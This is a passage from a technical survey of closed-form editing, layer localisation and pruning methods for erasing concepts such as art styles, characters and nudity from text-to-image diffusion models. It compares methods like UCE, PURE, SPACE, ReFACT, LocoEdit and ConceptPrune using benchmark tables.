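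An editor could supply more phrases. In *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) tried this for Pikachu, using between 6 and 50 natural prompts in an edit based on text embeddings. More prompts suppressed Pikachu more strongly but did more damage to other characters.

Their own method derives its directions from the output of the cross-attention layers while the model is drawing. They called it PURE in May 2026, in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, and later renamed it CASE. It works in four steps:

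1. The editor writes six short prompts for the target, such as "a photo of Pikachu", and six for each of nine related concepts to keep.
2. The model draws ten pictures from each prompt, with ten denoising steps per picture. At every step, the editor records each cross-attention layer's output, averaged over all positions in the picture. This yields 600 vectors per layer for the target.
3. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions in the target's vectors, enough to account for 95% of their variance, and does the same for the kept concepts. The matrices $P_F$ and $P_R$ project onto these two subspaces.
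4. The editor multiplies the layer's key and value projections on the left by $E = I - P_F(I - P_R)$.

PURE applies its operator to the output side of the matrix, while CURE applies one of the same form to the text side. Because a layer's output is a weighted average of values, multiplying $W_v$ by $E$ also multiplies the output by $E$, as long as the attention weights stay the same. An output in the kept subspace passes through unchanged. It's less clear why the same directions should matter for the keys, since the recorded vectors are averages of values. Each layer has its own $E$, so the edit generally can't be written as a single map on the embeddings.

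Every recorded vector is a mixture of the prompts' values, which stay fixed throughout generation, so the recordings add no text information to those values. The half-finished picture determines the proportions of the mixture, so the recordings emphasise the tokens that the picture uses. An ablation fits this explanation. When Moon and colleagues recorded only one denoising step, starting from pure noise, the edited model still drew the target 74.1% of the time, compared with 13.9% when they recorded ten steps. Directions from text embeddings gave 39.2%, with almost the same effect on related concepts.

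Moon and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the short prompts and tested them on longer, more natural prompts about the same target. The classifiers recognised 12% of these prompts when they used text-based directions and 66% when they used recorded ones, or 64% with only six recorded vectors. These figures don't include false alarms, and a classifier that labels too many prompts as matching the target would also score well, so the ablation is better evidence that the recordings help.

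The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ten concepts: three painters, three fictional characters, three celebrities and nudity. Each concept had 10,000 prompts from the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. The table shows how often a detector found the target, followed by how often it found the related concepts:

| Target | Unedited model | UCE | CURE | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 65.5% / 63.6% | 37.2% / 14.0% | 42.7% / 58.7% | 20.7% / 60.1% |
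| Characters | 85.5% / 66.3% | 1.1% / 48.2% | 46.3% / 58.3% | 7.7% / 59.8% |
| Celebrities | 68.5% / 62.1% | 0.2% / 47.4% | 48.2% / 58.9% | 10.2% / 60.7% |
| Nudity | 37.7% / 60.9% | 19.6% / 57.1% | 26.3% / 57.4% | 1.6% / 40.2% |

PURE removes far more than CURE while preserving related concepts slightly better, except for nudity. UCE erases characters and celebrities more completely but damages related concepts more.

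These prompts are varied, but they may not test descriptions that omit the name. Moon and colleagues call them direct prompts, and their published examples, such as Pikachu sitting on a pile of hay, include the name. The scores therefore mainly measure whether an edit still works when the name appears in new sentences. UCE's edits already do so for characters and celebrities.

*SHIFT* (2026) comes closer to testing descriptions. It steers a newer generator's activations during image generation, without changing the weights, using a direction estimated for "Snoopy". The prompts replaced the name with "Charlie Brown's dog", "the Peanuts dog" or "Schulz's beagle character". Steering lowered the images' CLIP scores for "Snoopy" from 22–25 to 14–17. A direction found in the activations can therefore also work on descriptions, but the test did not compare steering with a text-based edit.

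PURE depends heavily on its list of concepts to keep. Moon and colleagues supplied no such list when erasing nudity, and recognition of related concepts fell by about 21 points. Without a list, both the text-based edit and PURE erased Pikachu almost completely but damaged other characters much more than with one. As the list grew, Pikachu reappeared quickly under the text-based edit and more slowly under PURE. When PURE erased many styles without a list, the CLIP score for kept styles fell from 25.1 after one erasure to 19.6 after 100. UCE did worse, scoring 17.3 after 100.

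The later version of the paper also revised the nudity results. PURE's combined score for erasure, preservation, robustness and image quality rose from 0.528 to 0.608, but UCE's rose from 0.470 to 0.593, narrowing PURE's lead from 0.058 to 0.015.

### SPACE and the weakening on SDXL

SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, exposes another gap in coverage. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, found that UCE and SPEED barely affected artistic styles on it. They propose SPACE, which adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight to UCE's loss $L(W)$:

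$$\min_W\ L(W) + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}| .$$

This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. It has no derivative at zero, so the problem has no one-step formula, but each step of the solution does:

$$W^{(k)} = T_{\lambda\gamma}\big(\theta^{(k)} - \gamma\nabla L(\theta^{(k)})\big), \qquad T_\alpha(x) = \mathrm{sgn}(x)\,\max(|x|-\alpha,\,0).$$

$\theta^{(k)}$ extrapolates from the previous two matrices to speed up convergence, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The function $T_\alpha$ moves every weight towards zero by $\alpha$ and sets weights already within $\alpha$ of zero to zero. After 1,000 steps, which take less than two minutes on SDXL, 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights are zero. The edited matrices need about 190 megabytes of storage instead of 630.

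The table shows how often CLIP recognised four painters' styles on SDXL after each method had erased Van Gogh.

| Method | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SDXL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| UCE | 86% | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| SPEED | 92% | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| Concept Ablation | 76% | 88% | 82% | 92% |
| SPACE | 72% | 88% | 58% | 74% |

In one test, UCE left most of Van Gogh's style intact. Moon and colleagues found a much larger drop on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where their detector found his style in 67.9% of images before a UCE edit and 24.2% after it, but the two tests used different prompts and detectors. SPACE erases more of Van Gogh's style than UCE does, but it removes even more of Picasso's. When Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh and Monet together, Picasso stayed at 92%, so damage to other artists' styles is hard to predict.

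For nudity, the weakening is smaller and depends on the method. Measured on 142 I2P prompts, each method reduced the number of nude images by the following amounts:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 41% | 39% |
| SPEED | 28% | 16% |
| RECE | 74% | 62% |
| SPACE | 68% (96% with a stronger penalty) | 74% |

The SDXL comparison favours SPACE somewhat. Novello and Tonello redirected "nude woman" to "woman with clothes" for SPACE but kept "nudity" for UCE, which did worse with the more specific phrases.

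They attribute the weakening to SDXL's size. It has 340 million key and value parameters, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they argue that information about a concept is spread more thinly across the larger matrices. UCE's algebra gives little support to this explanation, because all the edited matrices share one embedding map, and adding rows or layers doesn't weaken that map.

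A better explanation may be that the edit covers too little of the text. SDXL has a second text encoder and also feeds a summary of the whole prompt into the U-Net outside cross-attention, where an edit to $W_k$ and $W_v$ can't affect it. That extra path can't be the only cause, since SPACE changes the same matrices as UCE and erases more, so the choice of directions seems to matter too. When Moon and colleagues repeated their comparison on SDXL, text-based directions barely suppressed fictional characters, while recorded directions worked better as the edit included more of them.

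The zeros do make a difference. With $\lambda = 0$, SPACE produced pictures much like UCE's, as expected, since both then minimise the same loss. Strengthening UCE's erasure term ruined the pictures before it removed the style cleanly. SPACE's penalty applies to the weights rather than to their change, so it weakens the whole text pathway while the preservation terms restore the concepts the editor listed. This could explain both its wider coverage and the damage to Picasso's style. This explanation also fits Novello and Tonello's finding that kept styles were still poor when the number of zeros levelled off, and recovered only with further steps.

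On Juggernaut-XL, a model derived from SDXL, raising the penalty strength $\lambda$ from 0.025 to 0.04 cut the number of nude images from 48 to 19, while UCE produced 55. But the stronger penalty also made images for prompts without nudity worse, raising KID, a measure related to FID, from 0.004 to 0.011.

### Newer and autoregressive generators

In June 2026, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* reported tests of UCE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity. Infinity is autoregressive, which means that it predicts an image piece by piece, from coarse to fine, instead of removing noise. Kumar, Joly and colleagues used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to identify ten styles and 20 objects:

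| Model | Erased style recognised, before → after | Erased object recognised, before → after | Other objects recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1% → 38.2% | 94.3% → 15.6% | 94.3% → 82.2% |
| FLUX | 31.8% → 32.6% | 95.3% → 12.6% | 95.3% → 82.3% |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8% → 31.4% | 95.6% → 27.5% | 95.6% → 69.3% |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2% → 23.3% | 96.4% → 24.7% | 96.4% → 69.4% |

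Kumar and colleagues report 67% "unlearning accuracy" for UCE on FLUX styles, meaning that LLaVA failed to find the style in 67% of images. But LLaVA failed just as often before the edit because FLUX draws these styles poorly, so UCE removed nothing measurable. UCE does remove most objects from all four models, but it also damages other objects, especially on Infinity.

The architecture explains part of the difficulty. *EraseAnything++* (2026) attributes the "concept residue" that older methods leave behind to FLUX's lack of separate cross-attention layers. Because FLUX keeps updating the text embeddings, later layers don't receive the vectors the editor solved for. *Z-Erase* (2026) describes a harder case, single-stream models, in which text and image tokens go through the same self-attention. Suppressing a concept in the text then also disturbs the image, and fine-tuning methods designed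 for older generators made these models collapse.

Text embeddings that change during generation can't be the only obstacle. Infinity computes its text embeddings once and uses ordinary cross-attention, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does. Yet UCE left more of the erased objects recognisable on Infinity than on FLUX. Infinity's text encoder, Flan-T5, has no mask to stop earlier words from absorbing information about later ones, so traces of a name may reach more of the prompt.

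Nudity on FLUX was easier to remove than style, but removing it reduced image quality. UCE cut the detector's count on the I2P prompts from 605 to 173, while FID rose from 21.3 to 30.7. Kumar and colleagues' own method, BLOCK, reached 153 with an FID of 22.8. It replaces the layers through which text enters the generator with a trained module that splits the text into separate features. The module then redirects the target's features to those of an empty token. Training takes 10 to 100 minutes per model, and coverage still depends on the training data. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, LLaVA recognised erased styles in 29% of images when the styles were in that data and 47% when they weren't.

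## Choosing where to edit: the text encoder and selected layers

Most closed-form methods edit the key and value projections in every cross-attention layer because the algebra is easiest there. Another option is to edit the text encoder, which processes a concept's name before it reaches those layers. This changes the name's embedding and also the embeddings of the end token and padding, which contain information from the name. A third option is to edit only a few layers of the U-Net. Researchers have chosen where to edit by testing which parts of the model a concept depends on.

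### Causal tracing

Basu and colleagues adapted causal tracing from ROME research. For a caption such as "airplane in the style of van gogh", adding noise to the word embeddings of "van gogh" removed the style. In the restored run, they kept those embeddings corrupted but replaced one layer's activations with those from a clean run at every denoising step.

If the style comes back in the restored run, the layer counts as causal. With $y$ for the caption, $x_{\text{corr}}$ for the corrupted picture and $x_a$ for the picture after restoring layer $a$, the layer's effect is

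$$\big|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x_a, y) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{corr}}, y)\,\big| .$$

The corrupted picture is the same for every layer, so Basu and colleagues ranked the layers by the CLIP score of the restored picture alone. To set a threshold for this score, they asked people whether restored pictures from ten captions per attribute matched the caption. They then traced 168 captions about objects, 560 about styles, 560 about colours and 56 about actions.

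Restoring any of many layers in the U-Net could bring a concept back, and which layers worked depended on the type of concept. Restoring the first self-attention layer recovered styles but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring one ResNet block recovered objects, and restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network recovered actions. The other cross-attention layers had little effect.

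The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Of its 24 layers (a self-attention layer and an MLP layer in each of 12 blocks), only the first self-attention layer restored the picture, and only at the last token of the subject's name. This held for all four attributes and for the larger encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. By contrast, in the language models Meng and colleagues had traced, the important layers were middle MLP layers.

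The layer's early position may partly explain this. Information restored in the first block can spread to the end token and padding through the other 11 blocks, while information restored near the end has few blocks left to spread through. But position alone would predict a gradual decline from block to block, not a single causal layer.

### DiffQuickFix: one matrix in the encoder

Basu and colleagues built an editing method, DiffQuickFix, on this result. A self-attention layer gathers information from the tokens a given token can attend to, then multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. DiffQuickFix edits this matrix in the encoder's first block. Let $k_i$ be the vector that reaches the matrix at the last token of the target's name, and $k_i^*$ the corresponding vector for the anchor. The new matrix minimises

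$$\sum_i \|W_{\text{out}}k_i - W_{\text{out}}^{\text{old}}k_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W_{\text{out}} - W_{\text{out}}^{\text{old}}\|_F^2 .$$

This loss has the same form as TIME's but uses different vectors, so the solution is again the old matrix times a map $M$, now built from the $k_i$ and $k_i^*$. The edited matrix is 768 by 768, or about 590,000 weights, compared with 19 million in the cross-attention projections. The edit takes less than a second.

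DiffQuickFix lowered the CLIP scores for erased styles and objects about as much as two fine-tuning methods did, and left the scores for nine other concepts essentially unchanged. It can also update facts. After an edit to "the President of the United States", the CLIP score for Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. When Basu and colleagues erased 50 artists at once, the average score for the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21, but this score doesn't measure damage to other styles.

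The same formula failed in the self-attention layers of the other 11 blocks, where the CLIP scores stayed high. Basu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the tracing had found the right place. The encoder's structure suggests a narrower explanation, because each layer adds its output to a running total for the token, which later layers take as input. Editing the first layer therefore changes the input to every later layer, while editing the sixth, for example, replaces only what that layer adds and leaves the target's earlier contributions in the total.

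Editing so early also has a drawback. At the first layer, a token has mixed only with the raw embeddings of the words before it, so the edit responds mainly to the literal words of the name. After Basu and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, the misspelling "van gog" didn't bring it back, but "Starry night painting", which shares no tokens with the name, did. When they redirected the Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in pictures of Paris.

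### ReFACT: a searched value in an MLP layer

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) also edits the text encoder, but applies ROME's update to the second matrix of an MLP layer. As in ROME, the memory key is an average over several prompts that contain the subject. ROME's method of searching for a value didn't work well here, so *ReFACT* uses a different one.

Let $E(x)$ be the end token's embedding for a text $x$. Let $E_v(s)$ be the same embedding for the prompt to be edited, $s$, after replacing the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $v$. Gradient descent then looks for

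$$v^* = \arg\min_v \frac{\exp\, d\big(E_v(s),\,E(x_1)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\, d\big(E_v(s),\,E(x_j)\big)} ,$$

where $d$ is the Euclidean distance and $x_1$ is the target text, such as "Joe Biden". The other texts are contrastive examples, including the old answer, "Donald Trump", and unrelated captions such as "a cat". The loss falls as the edited prompt moves towards the target relative to the other texts. The search takes up to two minutes on one graphics card, and then ROME's formula stores the result.

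ROME's formula also protects other associations. Arad and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same matrix to turn the Tower of Pisa into the Eiffel Tower. The prompt "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" then produced a tower without the couple, and the model also generated the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum.

They compared ReFACT with TIME on TIMED and on a new dataset, RoAD, whose 90 test entries change who fills a role or what an object looks like:

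| | TIMED: TIME | TIMED: ReFACT | RoAD: TIME | RoAD: ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 83.2% | 98.2% | 52.2% | 93.4% |
| Generality | 64.1% | 88.0% | 42.7% | 86.8% |
| Specificity | 76.0% | 79.2% | 75.4% | 95.4% |
| FID (unedited: 12.67) | 12.10 | 12.48 | 17.56 | 12.47 |

The large gap on RoAD is partly because TIME suits the task poorly. TIME needs two prompts that share most of their words, but RoAD includes edits such as "apple" to "avocado". For those entries, Arad and colleagues could apply TIME only to the padding tokens. TIMED is the fairer comparison. ReFACT's main advantage on TIMED is generality, which improves by 24 points, while specificity improves by only three.

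Editing the text encoder should generalize better. When ReFACT changes the representation of the subject's last token, later encoder layers pass the change on to the tokens that follow, in any prompt that contains the subject.

Arad and colleagues also made 90 edits in sequence, and all three scores dropped only slightly, although an edit that turned carnations into foxgloves had weakened after 20 edits. Xiong and colleagues, who developed EMCID, found that ReFACT was no longer reliable after 30 edits. The tests used different concepts, and many of TIMED's entries involve only a new colour or material, which may be easier to keep than a replaced object.

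ReFACT tends to change too much about faces. When Arad and colleagues used it to add glasses to a celebrity, the person's whole face changed. TIME preserved the face better. Editing a different layer helped slightly or not at all. This matters less when the aim is to erase the person, but it makes ReFACT unsuitable for small corrections to someone's appearance.

Their search for the best layer also conflicts with the idea that the encoder has only one useful place to edit. They tried ReFACT on 11 of the 12 MLP layers, and it clearly worked on all of them, though the validation sets are small. Efficacy ranged from 91% to 99% on TIMED's validation entries and was at least 99.6% on RoAD's.

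The choice of value probably explains the difference. DiffQuickFix takes its value from the anchor at the same layer, so it can't cancel what other layers have added. ReFACT adjusts its value until the end token has the desired representation, which lets one layer outweigh the others. If so, DiffQuickFix fails in later layers because the anchor's value is too weak there, not because those layers are unsuitable for editing.

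### LocoGen and LocoEdit: a few cross-attention layers

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on SDXL, which has two text encoders, and on DeepFloyd, which uses the text encoder T5. They found no single causal layer in the text encoding of either generator. In the U-Net, only about 5% of SDXL's layers could restore a concept, and DeepFloyd had no strong causal layers.

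LocoGen replaces tracing with a different test. A few adjacent cross-attention layers receive the embeddings of a prompt without the artist's name, while the other layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears, those few layers control it. With $L$ cross-attention layers and windows of $m$ adjacent layers, there are $L-m+1$ windows to try. For styles and objects, LocoGen picks the window that most reduces the CLIP score for the original prompt. For facts, it picks the window that most raises the score for the new answer.

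| Model | Style | Objects | Facts | Layers in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | from layer 8 | from layer 6 | from layer 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | from layer 8 | from layer 8 | from layer 7 | 3 |
| SDXL | from layer 45 | from layer 15 | from layer 45 | 3 to 5 |

In SDXL, a small fraction of the 70 cross-attention layers can control a style. OpenJourney, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, had the same controlling layers as version 1.5, which suggests that their location depends more on the architecture than on later training. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers changed with the prompt. Van Gogh's style depended on layers from 12 onwards, and Monet's on layers from 16 onwards.

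Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the swap. The paper reports that they confirmed an effect in 92.6% of cases, counting every rating above 1 on a five-point scale where 1 means no change. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 87% for facts, 62% for objects and 38% for styles. The chosen layers therefore influence style but often don't control it completely.

LocoEdit makes the change permanent by applying TIME's ridge formula to the keys and values in the chosen window, using the embedding of the subject's last token and $\lambda = 0.01$. The edited layers then behave as if they received $Mc$ in place of each embedding $c$, while the other layers still receive $c$. This limits the damage to unrelated prompts but leaves the concept's text available to most of the U-Net.

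In a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit matched DiffQuickFix on styles, did better on facts and did slightly worse on objects. On 320 ordinary prompts, the CLIP score was 30.04 before editing. After a style edit, it was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with DiffQuickFix. After an object edit, it was 29.40 with LocoEdit and 29.32 with DiffQuickFix. LocoEdit also reduced the CLIP scores for erased styles on SDXL, but by less than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Novello and Tonello later saw a similar weakness when they applied UCE to SDXL.

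LocoEdit produced incoherent pictures on DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder. T5 lacks CLIP's causal attention mask, so information about a concept can spread to tokens both before and after it. LocoGen replaces the embeddings of the whole prompt, but LocoEdit fits its edit to only one token. That token carries much of the concept in CLIP, but Basu and colleagues found that redirecting it wasn't enough with T5. They expect that redirecting every token would destroy too much other information.

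They also tried switching off individual neurons in the windows that LocoGen had found.

More recent generators, called diffusion transformers, replace the U-Net with a stack of attention blocks. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, look for control points in three of them, FLUX, PixArt-α and SANA. Trying every window would be slow, so they first measure how much each text token adds to the image features in each block:

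$$\mathrm{cont}_{ij} = \Big\|\sum_h a_{ij}^h\,v_j^h\,W_o^h\Big\| .$$

Here $a_{ij}^h$ is the attention from image position $i$ to text token $j$ in head $h$, $v_j^h$ is the token's value, and $W_o^h$ is the head's output matrix. They average this quantity over positions, prompts and random seeds, and select the blocks where it is highest for the concept's name. They check the selection by giving those blocks a neutral prompt, much as LocoGen does.

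The spread varied with the model and the concept. Concepts tended to depend on a narrow group of blocks in SANA and on more scattered blocks in PixArt-α. In FLUX, copyrighted characters and celebrities depended on fewer blocks than animals did. Swapping the prompt in only four blocks of PixArt-α removed the styles of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about 12. A fixed window like LocoGen's would therefore be too small for some artists. Zarei and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the selected blocks preserved unrelated content better than fine-tuning every block, but they didn't test a closed-form edit.

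### Restoring a concept and controlling it

In tracing experiments, the U-Net's cross-attention layers mattered little, yet LocoGen can remove a style by changing two of them. The results are compatible because tracing tests whether one layer is enough to bring a concept back, while LocoGen tests whether the concept survives when a few layers no longer contribute to it.

If the text is corrupted and a single cross-attention layer is restored in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the other 15 still receive the corrupted text, so one clean layer may not be enough to bring back the concept. Restoring a ResNet block or self-attention layer can bring it back even if the weights there store no knowledge of the concept. This is because the activations copied from the clean run already contain features of the picture, including whatever earlier cross-attention layers have added.

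Another experiment by Basu and colleagues supports this reading. Restoring a single ResNet block could still bring back the object when they replaced the entire caption with noise in every later cross-attention layer. This shows that the block's activations carried information about the object. The paper often describes the result as finding where the model stores knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show that the block's weights store that information.

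LocoGen also has a practical advantage for choosing where to edit, because its test closely resembles the edit. LocoGen changes the inputs to the key and value projections, and LocoEdit changes the projections themselves to similar effect. Tracing, by contrast, copies activations that no closed-form edit of the text pathway would reproduce.

### Warnings from language models

Research on language models gives another reason not to rely on tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and compared the results with how well edits worked at different layers. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

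Those percentages exaggerate the point a little. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But the result also held for MEMIT, for fine-tuning and for edits that erased a fact instead of replacing it. Across these tests, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

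Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have accumulated. ReFACT's edits succeed throughout the CLIP encoder, which fits that idea.

A successful edit is also weak evidence about where a model stores information. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a language model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, heads chosen for how well their activity distinguished true answers from false ones worked far better than random heads. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone matched fine-tuning the whole model.

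The same caution applies to DiffQuickFix. Its edit works at the layer that tracing identified and fails at other layers, but those failures all used one simple formula, and ReFACT succeeded at other layers with a stronger one. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem for memorised training images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where different pruning methods identify different weights as responsible for the same image.

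An editor can still use tracing to find promising layers, but has to test the edit itself, ideally by comparing it with the same edit in randomly chosen layers.

### The encoder or the U-Net

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, editing the text encoder has a wider effect than editing cross-attention and changes fewer weights. All text enters the U-Net through the encoder, so every cross-attention layer receives the altered embeddings, including those of the end token and its padding, which UCE changes only indirectly. MACE needs a separate step to remove traces of the concept from the surrounding words, whereas an encoder edit can prevent some of those traces from forming.

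An encoder edit is also easy to undo. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's published text encoder, so anyone with a copy of the edited model can replace the edited encoder with the original. The U-Net hasn't changed, so the concept comes back in full. A user could also undo the edit by fine-tuning the encoder on captioned paintings by the erased artist, as Basu and colleagues acknowledge.

Replacing the text encoder does not undo a cross-attention edit, because the edited matrices are in the U-Net. Restoring the old behaviour requires obtaining the original projection matrices or retraining them. Stable Diffusion's original matrices are public, so a cross-attention edit to it is only slightly harder to undo than an encoder edit. The difference matters more when a developer trains a new U-Net with a standard text encoder and releases only the edited version.

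The best site also depends on the generator. An encoder edit for SDXL would have to deal with two encoders, and SDXL lacks the single site that DiffQuickFix relies on. ReFACT doesn't need such a site, but its search relies on the end token summarising the prompt, as it does in CLIP. T5 wasn't trained to summarise a caption in one token, so editing generators that use it would require a different objective.

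## Switching off the neurons that respond to a concept

The methods described so far compute new weights from an equation, so the editor has to decide what will replace the concept. Pruning sets selected weights to zero instead. The editor finds the parts of the network that respond more strongly when a prompt contains the concept, then disconnects them. SPACE, from Novello and Tonello, also sets many weights to zero, but it uses a penalty in its equation rather than measured responses.

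In papers on pruning, "neuron" can mean a single weight in a matrix, one entry of a vector, or one unit of a separate network trained to analyse the model. A claim that a few neurons carry a concept depends heavily on which meaning is used.

### ConceptPrune step by step

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, pruned the feed-forward networks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The U-Net has 16 of these networks, each placed after a self-attention layer and a cross-attention layer. Like the MLP layers that ROME edits, they process each position separately:

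$$h = \sigma(W_1 z), \qquad z' = W_2 h ,$$

where $z$ holds the image features at one position and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. ConceptPrune sets entries of $W_2$ to zero in five steps:

1. The editor writes pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat". The model draws both from the same starting noise.
2. At each denoising step, every weight gets a score for each set of prompts, $S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|h_j\|$. Here $\|h_j\|$ measures how active hidden unit $j$ is over all prompts and image positions. The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models by deleting the weights with the lowest scores.
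3. In each row of $W_2$, the method takes the highest-scoring weights for the concept prompts, usually the top 2%. It selects those that score higher with the concept than without it.
4. It combines the selections from roughly the first ten of 50 denoising steps, including any weight selected at least once.
5. It sets these weights to zero permanently.

Suppose a row has the weights 2, 1 and 0.1, and the activities of the three hidden units are 3, 4 and 10 with the concept and 5, 1 and 1 without it. Multiplying each weight by its unit's activity gives scores of 6, 4 and 1 with the concept and 10, 1 and 0.1 without it. If the method considers only the top two scores with the concept, it prunes the second weight but keeps the first, which scores higher without the concept. It also keeps the third weight, because although the third unit responds most specifically to the concept, its weight is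 too small to contribute much.

A weight's size affects its ranking but cancels out when the method compares the two sets of prompts, so a high-ranking weight qualifies even if its hidden unit is only slightly more active on prompts with the concept.

The selected weights make up 1% to 3% of the second-layer matrices and about 0.12% of the whole model. That is roughly a million weights, compared with 19 million for UCE. As a check, Chavhan and colleagues also pruned the weights that scored higher without the concept. In their example pictures, this removed the object and kept Van Gogh's style.

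### The 2024 results and later tests

The 2024 paper compared ConceptPrune with UCE on five painters, the I2P prompts and the ten Imagenette objects:

| | Unedited model | UCE | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score for erased styles | 42.1 | 32.8 | 26.9 |
| FID on ordinary captions, after style removal | 14.5 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| CLIP score on ordinary captions, after style removal | 31.3 | 31.3 | 29.9 |
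| Reduction in nude images | not applicable | 85.6% | 94.1% |
| Erased object recognised | not reported | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Other objects recognised | not reported | 80.2% | 80.4% |

ConceptPrune removed styles more thoroughly than UCE but did more damage to ordinary pictures. The two methods were almost equal on single objects. When Chavhan and colleagues repeated the object test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the conference version of *ConceptPrune* (2025), recognition of other objects rose to 85.9%. They took UCE's figures from its original paper, so differences in the test could explain part of ConceptPrune's lead over UCE.

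The conference version also covers newer models. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the average CLIP score for erased styles across the five painters was 26.5 with ConceptPrune and 28.5 with UCE. On SDXL, the scores were 27.5 and 28.9.

A later test found that ConceptPrune had a smaller effect on nudity. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, counted exposed body parts instead of nude images. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ConceptPrune lowered the count from 743 to 148, while UCE lowered it to 182. ConceptPrune's advantage was larger on version 1.5, where it lowered the count from 718 to 94 and UCE lowered it to 200.

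### Acting after text and image have mixed

UCE edits projections that receive only text embeddings, whereas a feed-forward layer receives image features that already include information from the text. If different prompts produce similar features, pruning the layer's neurons can affect the results for all of those prompts.

The nudity results fit this explanation. ConceptPrune's concept prompts all contain the word "naked", but the edit also works on the I2P prompts, many of which don't mention nudity.

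Results on SDXL provide further evidence, because some of that model's text input enters the U-Net outside cross-attention. Deng and colleagues found that their own pruning method, Forget-It-All, lowered the count of exposed body parts from 799 to 38, while UCE lowered it to 243. With ten objects erased at once, a classifier still recognised them in 3.2% of images after pruning and 12.6% after UCE.

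The nonlinear function in the feed-forward layer may also help protect other concepts. When it keeps a hidden unit almost inactive for unrelated pictures, deleting the unit's outgoing weights hardly changes those pictures. The key and value projections are linear and lack this protection.

Two groups compared places to prune. Chavhan and colleagues erased four objects one at a time, and Deng and colleagues erased ten together:

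| Weights pruned | Erased objects recognised, four singly | Erased objects recognised, ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, second matrix | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Feed-forward, first matrix | 32.8% | 7.0% |
| Cross-attention values | 29.4% | 73.4% |
| Cross-attention keys | not reported | 38.9% |
| Text encoder, second MLP matrix | 24.0% | not tested |

Chavhan and colleagues gave no score for the keys because pruning them distorted objects and textures. Both groups found the second feed-forward matrix best for pruning, even though they selected weights differently. But the best layer can depend on whether an edit deletes weights or rewrites them. Rewriting cross-attention worked well in Deng and colleagues' test, where the ten objects remained recognisable only 8.6% of the time after UCE solved for new keys and values.

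### Weights that several concepts share

Pruning has no preserve set, and when Chavhan and colleagues erased the English springer, a dog breed, the model also lost a few related breeds. This may come from their choice of prompt pairs. For an object, the pair might be "an English springer in a park" and "a park", so the comparison picks out weights that respond to dogs in general as well as to this breed. Using "a dog in a park" as the second prompt would probably spare more of the shared weights, much as a closely related anchor limits a closed-form edit.

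To erase several objects, ConceptPrune prunes every weight selected for any of them. In Chavhan and colleagues' test, 7% of the erased objects remained recognisable, compared with 4% for UCE. They write that ConceptPrune preserved unrelated concepts better, but the evidence is mixed. Its FID was slightly better than UCE's (17.5 against 17.7), but its CLIP score on ordinary captions was worse (29.9 against 31.0).

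Deng and colleagues measured the damage more directly by erasing five Imagenette objects together and keeping the other five:

| Method | Erased objects recognised | Kept objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.3% | 94.3% |
| UCE | 5.5% | 71.9% |
| ConceptPrune | 2.7% | 52.4% |
| Forget-It-All | 2.1% | 76.7% |

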